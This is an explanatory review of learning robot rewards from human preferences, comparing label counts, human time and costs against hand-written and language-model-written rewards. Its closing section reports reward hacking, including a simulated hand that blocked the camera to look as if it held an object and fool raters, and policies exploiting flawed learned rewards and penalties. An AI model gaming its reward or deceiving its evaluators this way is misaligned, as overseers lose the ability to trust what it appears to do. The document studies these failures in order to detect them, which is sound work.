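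The rewards were good enough to train with. A Franka arm that initially put a bowl on a table in 20 per cent of attempts reached 85 per cent after about 40 minutes of practice with *Robometer*, and 55 per cent with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the highest score for moving the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. Nobody labelled any clips for this task, and people only put the objects back between attempts. However, the arm started from a policy that other researchers had trained on a large set of recordings from the same kind of robot. Without the initial 20 per cent success rate, practice would have been much slower, if it had worked at all.

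### Which savings reach a new task on a new robot

Some of these methods require only that the robot can move and that a person can judge its movements, while others depend on data that may not be available for a new robot.

| Method | Human input for the new task | What else it uses | On a new robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, then comparisons | Demonstrations and, on Atari, 1,100 to 6,800 labels | An expert's skill | Works if someone can operate the robot |
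| T-REX | One ranking of existing runs | Runs of clearly different quality | Works once such runs exist |
| *PEBBLE* | 50 to 1,400 labels for movement, thousands for manipulation | Unsupervised practice | Works, if the practice is safe |
| Optimal-transport guesses | 5 to 10 labels | Stored runs of the same task and a video network | Works once such runs exist |
| Few-shot preference learning | About a twentieth of the usual labels | Comparisons from similar tasks | Needs those tasks on a similar robot |
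| RL-VLM-F | A sentence | A general vision-language model | Works in principle, with unreliable answers |
| *Robometer* | A sentence | A million recordings, mostly of other robots | Partly tested |

The last row matters most because its potential saving is the largest. *Robometer*'s training data included neither the SO-101 nor the Trossen arms, yet its accuracy was 90.0 per cent on the SO-101 and 76.2 per cent on the Trossen, compared with 75.0 and 85.4 per cent on the two set-ups with the familiar Franka arm. In a separate test on the SO-101 with a mixture of good and poor recordings, its rewards led to about 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. These results show that the model transfers to new arms, but every test used an arm handling household objects in view of a camera, and none used a walking robot or a swarm.

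More data from the new setting still helps substantially. On a collection of 11,000 robot failures and corrections, *Robometer* scored 0.44 for ordering runs without further training and 0.80 after training on that collection. The model also can't detect contact forces or the firmness of a grip until something visibly goes wrong.

Its training pairs also show only which run got further with the task, not whether a particular person would rather have the robot move slowly, keep the knife away from guests or use the spatula instead of its gripper. Someone still has to answer questions about preferences of that kind, and *PEBBLE*'s 50 to 200 queries or DemPref's demonstration and short list of comparisons are a better estimate of the feedback needed than zero.

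## Working with real people and physical robots

Most of the label counts so far come from experiments in which a program answers queries instantly and without fatigue, and a simulated robot returns to its starting position automatically. Few experiments have used people or physical robots, and those that did were small. They suggest that answering queries is often a minor part of the work.

### Five answers from a fallible expert

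In *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, to drive up to a motionless robot whose lights were on. The task was a simplified version of docking, in which swarm robots join to form a larger robot. The program reduced each camera image to one of 16 states: five distances to the lights in each of three directions, plus "nothing in sight". The robot could stay put, drive forwards or backwards, or turn left or right.

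In each round, the robot moved for 80 steps. The expert compared the run with their memory of the best one so far, triggered the robot's front sensors for "better" or its rear sensors for "worse", and carried the robot back to the start. The researchers repeated the experiment five times, and after five answers the robot reached the target every time. The camera took four images a second, so if the robot took one step per image, a run lasted 20 seconds and all the training took a few minutes.

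Five answers were enough because, as with the cart-pole, most of the information came from elsewhere. The researchers had defined the states by hand and given the program a model of how each action changes the state. The task was also easy, because the robot could reach the target without losing sight of it.

The experts were the researchers themselves, and they still made mistakes. In one repetition, the expert's third answer was to prefer a run that had spent much less time at the target. The program then gave "nothing in sight" a higher weight than any other state, which made the policy worse, but it recovered one round later. The program used the ridge noise model, which allows for mistakes. The group's earlier program, APRIL, didn't allow for them, and trying it on a robot had convinced the researchers that they couldn't ignore mistakes.

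A companion paper on the same trials, *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, adds a third answer, "neither better nor worse", for pairs of equally useless runs. The program stores it as two opposite preferences, which favours utility functions that score both runs the same. But if the expert gives this answer too often, the robot gets no guidance. Akrour and colleagues concluded that the expert must distinguish bad runs from very bad ones early on, and later distinguish visiting the target from staying there.

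### Learning to grasp from a few ratings

In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues taught a robot arm with a five-fingered hand to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. The robot had no camera or information about the object. In each attempt it chose settings for 15 finger joints, and afterwards the program recorded the force at each fingertip. A person rated some of the attempts from −1,000 to 1,000.

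The researchers used ratings because a comparison gives only one bit of information, while psychological experiments suggest that people can convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a single quantity. That is enough to distinguish about 3 to 15 levels. The rating scale has far more levels than that, so the program treats each rating as the true reward plus a random error.

It fits a Gaussian process, which predicts the reward of an unrated grasp from the ratings of grasps with similar forces. The similarity of two grasps o and o′ is

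k(o, o′) = θ₀² × e^(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²)

where ‖o − o′‖ is the distance between their fingertip forces, θ₁ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and θ₀ sets how much rewards vary overall. Suppose the person has rated one grasp at 800, with a negligible error. For a grasp at a distance of θ₁, the program predicts 0.61 × 800, or about 485, and its uncertainty, measured as variance, is 63 per cent of what it was before the rating. For a very different grasp, it predicts 0 and is as uncertain as before.

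After every 15 attempts, the program picks the attempt most likely to beat the best one rated so far. It requests a rating only if its uncertainty is more than three times the typical error in a rating. In a simulated reaching task, raising this threshold from 1.3 to 1.5 times the typical error roughly halved the number of ratings, with a moderate loss of performance. Each rating also takes extra robot time, because the robot repeats the attempt for the person to see.

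The robot made 150 attempts in each of three trials. It learned a good grasp in all three, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. The third trial needed the most because a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts. The old grasp stopped working, the robot produced forces that weren't in the program's data, and the program requested more ratings until the robot had learned a different grasp. A program that collected all its ratings at the start couldn't have adapted this way.

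For comparison, Daniel and colleagues wrote a reward that aimed for a certain total force across the fingers. In two trials, the robot trained on this reward was reliably picking up the box by the end, and in the third it succeeded in 10 of the last 15 attempts. Unlike the robot trained on ratings, it didn't keep the box in its original orientation. They call their formula naive, so the comparison doesn't rule out a better one, but they point out that orientation is hard to express through fingertip forces alone. The person rating the grasps only had to give higher ratings to those that kept the box level.

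The learned reward also worked for a wooden pestle, which has a different shape. The robot learned to grasp it reliably using the six ratings from the first trial, and the program requested no more. The researchers tried this only once.

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, report that they served as the human experts themselves. In the simulated reaching task, they also compared a human rater with a program that added random errors to the true reward, and the robot learned similarly from both. This result partly supports using simulated raters, but only as stand-ins for people who know the method well.

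The 2015 paper also proposes asking for a rating only when it would change the robot's behaviour:

expected policy divergence = E[KL(policy updated with the rating ‖ policy updated without it)]

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows the more they differ. The program averages over the ratings it predicts the person might give. In the reaching task, this rule performed about as well as the original with fewer ratings, because the original kept requesting ratings after the policy had stopped improving.

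### When the person can feel the result

Only the person taking a bottle from a robot can feel how hard the robot holds on, whereas someone watching can judge a grasp. *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (2016) studies such handovers, where what counts as good also depends on whether the person is running or sitting down.

In *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined preference learning with 1,000 recorded handovers between people. Their robot adjusts its motion as the receiver moves, and its controller regulates contact forces for safety. In user studies, these handovers were faster and more comfortable than ones that assumed a stationary receiver. This comparison measures the benefit of following the receiver but not how much the preferences contributed.

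Exoskeleton users have to try each option physically. Tucker and colleagues (2020) had people walk in a lower-body exoskeleton and say which gait they preferred, and their program used the answers to choose the next gait. Comparing gaits this way takes far more effort than comparing two short videos, so saving even a few queries is worthwhile.

Cabi and colleagues (2019) instead collected feedback on recordings, so nobody had to wait beside the robot. Annotators watched recordings of a robot arm and drew a curve showing how well the task was going at each moment, a method called reward sketching. The team trained a reward model on these curves, used it to score a large store of recordings, and trained policies on the scored recordings. A sketch gives information about every moment of a run, but like any rating, it depends on the annotator using the scale consistently.

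### Human labels and simulated ones

In the 2017 control experiments, the contractors' labels ranged from half as useful as simulated labels to equally useful. Luu and colleagues more recently compared the two kinds of labels using their optimal-transport method, which starts from ten labels per task. They used existing human labels for the locomotion tasks and collected new ones for the manipulation tasks from four people who didn't work in robotics.

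| Stored runs | Simulated teacher | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained and expert | 105.7 | 109.3 |
| Walker, from early training | 66.3 | 59.4 |
| Walker, partly trained and expert | 108.1 | 90.8 |
| Open a door | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Open a drawer | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| Slide a plate | 57.6 | 55.9 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| Average | 78.6 | 75.5 |

The two walker datasets account for all of the difference in the average, which combines locomotion scores with success rates in per cent. On the four manipulation tasks, the averages are 67.6 and 67.2 per cent, so human labels worked about as well as simulated ones.

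The table also leaves out a dataset on which human labels worked better, which consists of hopper runs from early training. Simulated labels didn't work well on it with any of the methods, even in large numbers, so Luu and colleagues used human labels for it in their main experiments. Including this dataset would have narrowed the gap and might have reversed it.

Other studies also found that some methods do better with simulated labels and others with human ones. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that some older methods did better with simulated labels on easy tasks such as locomotion, and warns that tests with simulated teachers can be misleading. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one method did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones, while two others performed about the same with both. Using a simulated teacher may therefore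 change which method looks best, which matters more for choosing a method than a difference of a few points in the average score.

### Teachers with known flaws

Lee and colleagues tried to make simulated teachers more realistic by adding one human flaw at a time. Their B-Pref benchmark calculates a total for each clip of H steps as Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ, multiplies it by a constant β, and puts the result into the logistic formula. A large β makes the teacher more consistent, and a γ below 1 gives the end of the clip more weight than the beginning. The ideal teacher has γ = 1 and an infinite β, so it always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

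| Flaw | How the teacher answers |
|---|---|
| Noise | Follows the formula with β = 1, so it often gets close comparisons wrong |
| Mistakes | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, even when the difference is obvious |
| Short memory | Uses γ = 0.9, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry about 65% of the weight |
| Skipping | Refuses to choose if both clips score below 10% of what the current policy typically earns in that time |
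| Ties | Calls the clips equal if their scores differ by less than that amount |

Wrong answers did the most obvious damage. Both *PEBBLE* and an updated version of the 2017 method often performed poorly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. Skipped questions and ties did not cause this harm, and on difficult tasks such as walking on four legs, they led to better results than the ideal teacher's answers. One possible reason is that the ideal teacher always names a winner, even when the clips are almost identical, and the program then tries to make their predicted rewards differ. Giving people a "can't tell" button therefore makes sense.

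Lee and colleagues tried having the program treat every answer as only 95 per cent certain, similar to the 2017 allowance for random answers. This barely helped when the teacher was wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Ibarz and colleagues found that real annotators made errors 5 to 10 per cent of the time in their Atari experiments. When they gave a simulated teacher similar error rates, most games were hardly affected, but results on Montezuma's Revenge were significantly worse. The acceptable error rate may therefore depend on the task.

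*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses unlabelled experience to teach the reward model how actions change the robot's state, which requires no human answers. With 50 labels, *PEBBLE* reached 21 per cent of the performance achieved with the true reward for a two-legged walker and 38 per cent for a four-legged robot. The new method reached 62–66 and 65–85 per cent. It helped most when labels were few or the teacher gave wrong answers, but the gains on manipulation tasks were smaller.

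### Preparing the robot and the people

In the grasping experiment, the robot made 150 attempts per trial and the expert rated between 6 and 27 of them. The box had to be put back before each attempt, so a trial required roughly 5 to 25 times as many resets as ratings. A device that put the box back automatically would have saved much more work than halving the number of ratings.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, warn that training with live feedback can expose people and hardware to unsafe behaviour while the robot explores. Training on stored runs avoids this, but then people can't correct the new policy's mistakes until it runs on the robot. Daniel and colleagues used a learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. They chose it partly to keep old ratings relevant, but smaller changes should also make the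 robot's next attempt more predictable. Limits on speed and force are still necessary, because a small change to a policy can cause a large change in movement.

The person and the program need information about the same events, so Knox and colleagues' TAMER robot needed an alarm to signal when the cameras lost the object. With the grasping robot, the expert could see the box's orientation, but the reward model received only forces. The method still worked because level and tilted grasps produced different enough forces. If two behaviours look different to the person but give the reward model identical inputs, more labels won't help it distinguish them.

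Akrour and colleagues suspected that experts make more mistakes when judging whole runs, and wanted to use short, well-chosen parts instead. Choosing where each part should start is difficult.

**Fatigue.** Lee and colleagues allowed *PEBBLE* up to 10,000 or 20,000 queries on manipulation tasks. In 2017, contractors took three to five seconds per answer. At that rate, 20,000 queries would take one person 17 to 28 hours. Spreading the work over several sessions helps, and repeating a few early queries later shows whether the person's answers have changed. A changed answer may reflect tiredness or a real change of mind, so it is worth asking the person before discarding any labels.

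### Users who want different things

Collecting more labels doesn't resolve disagreements between users. Suppose 70 out of 100 users prefer a fast run to a slow one. A single reward model learns that the fast run wins 70 per cent of the time. It would learn the same thing if all 100 users slightly preferred speed and sometimes made mistakes. The robot goes fast in both cases, even though 30 users in the first case wanted it to go slowly.

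Training a separate policy for each user requires enough labels from every one of them. It can also be difficult to get approved. Kim and colleagues give the example of medical exoskeletons, for which US rules require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. Their method, PREC, trains a small number of policies for groups of users with similar preferences:

1. The program learns from everyone's recorded clips how actions change the robot's state. This step doesn't use any labels.
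2. It calculates how likely each user's labels are under each group's reward model, and assigns the user to the group with the best match.
3. It retrains each group's reward model on its members' labels. Other users' labels also count, but with a small weight, so that a group with few members doesn't overfit.
4. It repeats the second and third steps.

A group can be a clear match for a user even if its reward model predicts individual answers poorly. Suppose a user gives 50 labels, and one group's model assigns each a probability of 0.7 while another's assigns 0.6. The full set of labels is then (0.7/0.6)⁵⁰, or more than 2,000, times as likely under the first model.

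Kim and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots with 30 simulated users, who each labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. The users gave different weights to three qualities, such as stability, energy use and a regular gait. When the users were divided into three or five groups, they were more satisfied on average than with one shared policy or a separate policy for each user. This mostly held when the researchers altered 28 per cent of the labels.

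Some users were still poorly satisfied. On a scale from 0 to 1, average satisfaction with the four-legged ant was 0.47, but only 0.17 among the least satisfied 30 per cent. For the cheetah, the figures were 0.80 and 0.57. Real users may be harder to group, since their preferences can change over time and may depend on qualities that nobody thought to include.

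## Counting the cost against a hand-designed reward

A robot that learns from ten human answers may take as much time to train as one that learns from a thousand, because each answer may take a minute and the robot may need weeks of practice. A reward that an engineer writes by hand needs no answers, but it takes the engineer's time and often several failed attempts.

### Four costs

A fair comparison of the two approaches has to count human time and processor time, in addition to human labels and environment steps. Human time includes answering preference queries and any time spent resetting or watching the robot. Processor time covers running the simulator and training the networks.

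Both routes pay for practice and computing, but they use people's time differently:

cost of a learned reward = labels × time per label × wage + practice + computing

cost of a written reward = versions × (time per version × wage + practice + computing)

An engineer usually tests a reward by training a robot on it, so each rejected version uses a training run. If a learned reward fails and someone has to start again, the failed run should be counted too.

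The table gives these costs for some of the experiments described so far. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Task | Teacher | Labels | Human time | Practice | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a maze, 2011 | Simulated | 39 runs ranked | None | About 5.5 million simulated steps | – |
| Wheeled robot Nexi, per behaviour, 2013 | A researcher | Button presses | 7 to 39 minutes | The same 7 to 39 minutes | – |
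| E-puck drives to another robot, 2013 | Researchers | 5 | A few minutes | About 500 physical steps | – |
| Grasp a box, 2014 | Researchers | 6 to 27 ratings | – | 150 physical attempts | – |
| Swing up a two-link arm, 2016 | Simulated | 16 | None | Up to 75,000 simulated steps | Under 0.1 seconds to fit the weights |
| Backflip, 2017 | Researchers | 900 | Under an hour | About 70 simulated hours | – |
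| One Atari game, 2017 | Contractors | 5,500 | About 5 hours | 50 million simulated steps | About a day on one machine |
| Put a bowl on a table, 2026 | *Robometer* | 0 | Resetting objects | About 40 physical minutes | A large pretrained model |

The tasks are too different for the table to rank the methods. "None" under human time is also misleading, because a simulated teacher answers from a reward function that somebody had to write.

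### From labels to minutes

The 700 comparisons for a 2017 control task take about 47 minutes at four seconds each, the middle of the contractors' range. The clips contain 35 minutes of footage, which takes 17.5 minutes to watch if each pair plays side by side and only once. The remaining time, about half an hour, is spent understanding the clips and choosing between them.

The 47 minutes leave out some of the contractors' time. According to the instructions that Christiano and colleagues printed, contractors had to sign up for time slots and sometimes wait for the server to produce more clips. Those who judged Atari clips had to play the game for five minutes first.

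Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

As an illustration, suppose that every answer takes 2.5 seconds of thought plus the running time of one clip:

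| Clip length | Time per answer | Answers per hour | Footage judged per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 1,385 | 5 minutes |
| 1.5 seconds | 4 seconds | 900 | 45 minutes |
| 15 seconds | 17.5 seconds | 206 | 103 minutes |

Lengthening each clip from 0.1 to 1.5 seconds makes it 15 times as long but reduces the number of answers by only a third. Going from 1.5 to 15 seconds reduces the number by more than three-quarters, and each answer has to cover ten times as many steps.

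This also explains how Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had in *APRIL* and *Programming by Feedback*, in less than ten times the human time. The earlier comparisons were of whole runs. For both ratios to hold, each must have taken more than ten times as long as a clip comparison, or over 40 seconds if comparing clips takes four. The human time for the earlier work must be partly an estimate, though, because simulated teachers gave most of those answers.

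### The 2017 bill

Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of one Atari run. Providing about 5,000 labels took roughly five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing took about a day, or about $25, on a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card that rented for roughly $700 a month.

They concluded that further reductions in labels were already bringing diminishing returns. Halving the number of labels would lower the total from $61 to $43, and halving it again would save only $9 more. A method that needed no labels would still cost $25.

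This conclusion depends on the rater's wage. If the judgements required a specialist paid $50 an hour, five hours would cost $250, ten times the cost of the computing, and reducing the number of labels would matter again. The estimate also excludes the time the researchers spent designing the system and writing the instructions.

Using a physical robot changes the calculation much more, because it cannot run faster than real time. The Atari program took 50 million steps, with 15 steps per second of play. That took about a day in a simulator, but a physical robot running at 15 steps per second would need 39 days without a break.

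If a physical robot needed the backflip's 70 hours of practice and someone on the minimum wage had to watch it, the supervision would cost about $508 and the 900 comparisons about $7. Removing every comparison would save little more than 1 per cent of the total, while shortening the practice by a tenth would save about $51, before counting repairs. Asking people more questions would therefore make sense if it produced a better reward that shortened the practice.

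### Writing a reward by trial and error

OpenAI's backflip formula took two hours to write, longer than the comparisons took. This is a single case, but other researchers have studied how engineers write rewards.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers also paid 30 experts $40 each for a one-hour session to train an agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger.

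The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The experts tried 4.1 different rewards on average, and 53 per cent submitted a final reward that failed to encode the task, so even a perfect learner would do the wrong thing for some positions of the food and water.

One expert chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | +0.3 |
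| Not hungry | −0.35 | +1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the best state has the highest value and the worst has the lowest. Drinking earns 0.3 at almost every step, while walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way and losing a point per step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent arrives without thirst only 39 per cent of the time.

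Most of the experts (83 per cent) set the reward values by asking how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. Trainers who reward a robot by pressing buttons also tend to judge the present moment. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97 per cent of the experts made the task harder than necessary by adding other rewards or penalties.

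The second problem was overfitting, in which a reward suits one learning algorithm or its settings but works badly with others. Booth and colleagues studied the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least for the easiest positions. They retrained agents on every reward these experts had tried, using three standard algorithms. Fifteen of the experts had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of the algorithms.

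A larger computer experiment suggests that this is common. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards with two settings of the discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8. The rankings of the rewards under the two settings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). An engineer who changes the algorithm may therefore have to repeat the trial and error. However, the experiments used only one small task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to robots.

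### Flaws in published rewards

More time and a more serious purpose don't seem to solve the problem. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied eight sanity checks to published rewards for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Researchers described how they had designed the rewards in eight publications. In every case, they had started with a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the features until the car drove acceptably.

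The study also found that only one of ten papers fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and the conditions that end a run. All of these affect what the car learns. Without them, other engineers can't check the reward or reuse it safely, and may have to repeat the work.

The great advantage of a hand-designed reward is that, once written, it needs no human feedback. It can score each of 50 million steps, and keep scoring if the robot practises for another month. But if the formula describes the wrong goal, more practice only makes the robot better at pursuing that goal.

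The formula may also be right for the situations its designer had in mind and wrong elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that meets a new type of terrain. The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training situations, not as a complete definition of the goal. The program infers which other goals fit that evidence, and the robot acts cautiously where those goals conflict. In the paper's experiments, this helped reduce harmful side effects.

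### Tuning weights by hand or learning them

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) compared designing a reward by hand with learning one from preferences on the same task. A simulated spacecraft had to land between two flags, and its reward was a weighted sum of eight given features. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven practitioners then watched 15 of the pairs and tried to find weights that matched the researcher's preferences.

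Five of the practitioners saw only the total reward that their weights gave to each clip. The other six also saw a score for how well the weights agreed with the 148 answers. Without ties, the score is

(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

so weights that agree with 130 of the 148 answers score 0.76. For comparison, the researchers also fitted the weights to the answers automatically, using either the usual cross-entropy loss or a smooth version of the agreement score.

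| How the weights were chosen | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|
| By hand, about 50 adjustments | 20% |
| By hand with the agreement score, about 44 adjustments | 63% |
| Learned with cross-entropy | 50% |
| Learned with the smooth agreement score | 70% |
| The task's original reward | 100% |

Learning with the smooth agreement score did significantly better than tuning by hand without the score, and about as well as tuning with it. The difference between the two learned rewards could be due to chance. The experiment also put the practitioners at a disadvantage, because they couldn't train a spacecraft between adjustments, as engineers normally would, and had to match someone else's preferences. With five people in a group, one good or bad set of weights changes the average a lot.

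The original reward still did best. Its designers presumably had more time to tune it. New users can reuse it for free, so comparisons don't save money on a task that already has a good reward.

The same study found a larger gap when a neural network had to learn the whole reward from human ratings, which the researchers converted into thousands of comparisons per person. On the hopper, the better of the two learning methods reached an average return of 1,011, about what a hopper earns by standing still for a full run, compared with 2,540 for the true reward. The 2017 method came much closer to the true reward's results on a modified hopper task, but people kept answering questions while that robot trained, whereas Muslimani and colleagues trained their reward models beforehand on a fixed set of ratings.

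### Reward code from language models

Language models have greatly reduced the work of writing a reward. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without its reward. Their program then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as code.
2. The program trains a policy on each one.
3. It keeps the reward whose policy does best on a separate measure of success.
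4. It shows GPT-4 how each part of that reward changed during training and requests 16 improved versions.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. This is more impressive because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards. But Eureka could pick the best of many attempts, training up to 400 policies per task over five separate searches of five rounds each.

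Eureka also did better when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. This fits the grid experiment, where the experts knew that hunger and thirst mattered but still chose bad reward values.

Later methods use less computing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods and two new ones, using Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards. A search typically trained 40 policies for a million steps each. Those 40 million steps come to about 89 hours at the hopper's 125 steps a second, not much more than the 70 hours of practice for the 2017 backflip. Each further round of revision helped less, probably because the revisions mostly adjusted the weights. One method trained for about a tenth as many steps as the others and lost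 less performance than the researchers expected.

Most of these methods need a program that scores policies, which someone also has to write. That program can be wrong in the same ways as a hand-designed reward. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. On another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's arm but at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Only two people, both study authors, rated the behaviour, but recognising these failures doesn't require fine judgement.

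### Code and comparisons on the same tasks

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) combined reward code with human preferences and compared the result with ordinary preference learning. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes six rewards and the program trains a policy on each. A person picks the best and worst of the six videos, and GPT-4 uses these choices to write new rewards. Finding the best video takes five comparisons and finding the worst takes four more, so five rounds take 45. Choosing the overall winner takes another four, for a total of 49.

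These are the scores on four of the nine simulated tasks, with a simulated teacher. Higher is better, and each is the best of five experiments:

| Task | *PEBBLE*, 49 queries | *PEBBLE*, 15,000 queries | Code without preferences | Code with 49 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged ant | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 | 12.04 |
| Humanoid | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 | 9.23 |
| Open a cabinet | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
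| Turn an object in a robot hand | 0.26 | 0.25 | 9.48 | 13.23 |

The combined method did better with 49 queries than *PEBBLE* did with 15,000, which would take almost 17 hours to answer at four seconds each. But the third column shows that most of the advantage didn't come from preferences. Even without any feedback, the best of GPT-4's 30 rewards beat *PEBBLE* on all four tasks. GPT-4 had the task description and the source code, while *PEBBLE* had to learn the goal from the answers alone.

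Five volunteers then replaced the simulated teacher on five of the tasks. Four of the scores fell between those for code without preferences and those for code with simulated answers. Preferences helped more clearly in making a humanoid jump like a person. Without feedback, the humanoid typically lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. A volunteer's choices led to a jump with both legs bent, and 17 of 20 other people preferred that jump.

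The number of queries does not show how long the process takes. The robot has to train from scratch on every new reward, so the volunteers waited several hours between rounds, and a full experiment took up to a day on one graphics card. The 2017 method needed many more answers to teach a backflip, but a person could give them all in under an hour while the robot practised.

### When each route makes sense

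Writing a reward by hand takes less work than learning one from preferences when the robot or simulator already measures success, such as forward speed or whether a drawer is open. The case is stronger if many robots will use the same reward, since the engineer only has to write it once. If there is also a fast simulator and a reliable test of success, it makes sense to have a language model write the reward code and the engineer check the resulting behaviour.

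Comparisons are worth collecting when people can recognise good behaviour, such as a natural-looking jump, but no available measurement captures it. The important differences must be visible in the clips. A rater can't see how hard a robot presses on someone's arm, so a written limit on force would work better. People also need to be available while the robot trains.

Many tasks have both kinds of goal. An engineer can write a formula for the goals that are easy to measure and use comparisons to set its weights, as in the landing task, or to learn whatever the formula leaves out. This needs far fewer answers than learning everything from comparisons, but the answers can't set a weight for a feature the engineer forgot to include.

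On a physical robot, the number of training runs usually matters more than whether the reward is written by an engineer or learned from comparisons. Training forty trial policies may be practical in a simulator but impossible on a machine that someone has to reset by hand. If the simulator is accurate enough, an engineer can test written rewards there first and check only the best one on the robot. If it isn't, a method that adjusts the reward during training avoids retraining the robot from scratch for each new version of the reward.

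## How a learned reward goes wrong and how to check it

An engineer can check a hand-designed reward for mistakes by reading it. A learned reward is often a network with thousands of weights, so its mistakes usually appear only after a robot has trained on it. Even then they can be hard to see, because the robot may satisfy the person judging it, or score well on the researchers' usual tests, without doing the intended task.

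### A hand that only seemed to hold the object

In one of OpenAI's 2017 experiments, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video although the hand wasn't holding anything. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, attributes the failure to the single camera view.

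The reward model may have been working correctly here, since it predicted what people would prefer. More labels from the same camera would only have reinforced the raters' mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera should also work, as should a measurement that doesn't depend on the view, such as whether the object rises with the hand.

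### The right answers for the wrong reasons

A reward model can predict preferences almost perfectly and still teach the wrong behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulated tasks with known rewards. For each task, they trained an expert policy and replaced some, all or none of its actions with random ones, which gave 324 runs of varying quality. A simulated teacher compared all 52,326 possible pairs without mistakes. The researchers tested the reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs, then used it to train a robot for a million steps.

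| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an arm's tip to a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave higher totals to these poor policies than to the good ones (45.0 against 3.4 for the first task). The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore done its job, and the fault was in the rewards it was given to maximise.

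In the first task, the arm folded up and spun. Speed had a very weak positive correlation with reward in the training runs, so the model gave it a small positive weight. The spinning arm moved far faster than anything in those runs, so even a small weight on speed added a lot to the learned reward.

In the feeding task, nearly every training run brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. If the spoon ends 20 centimetres in front of the mouth in one run and 5 in another, the second run ranks higher under both "the smaller the distance, the better" and "the further back, the better". The two rules give different rankings only when the spoon passes the mouth, which almost never happened in training. The model learned something close to "the further back, the better", and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

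The test pairs couldn't reveal either mistake, because they came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning then took the robot to states that neither set covered.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the arm's performance. It didn't help with the feeding task, where the model needed the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Larger networks didn't reliably help. When the teacher got just under 3 per cent of comparisons wrong, a lower error rate than that of real annotators, policies became much worse while test accuracy stayed high.

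Over 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues also added comparisons of the newest policy's runs, but the robots still performed poorly. They call this test preliminary, but it suggests that continued labelling, which prevented the endless rallies in Pong, isn't always enough. A penalty for straying from the training states made the results worse, because the robot found ways to exploit the penalty too.

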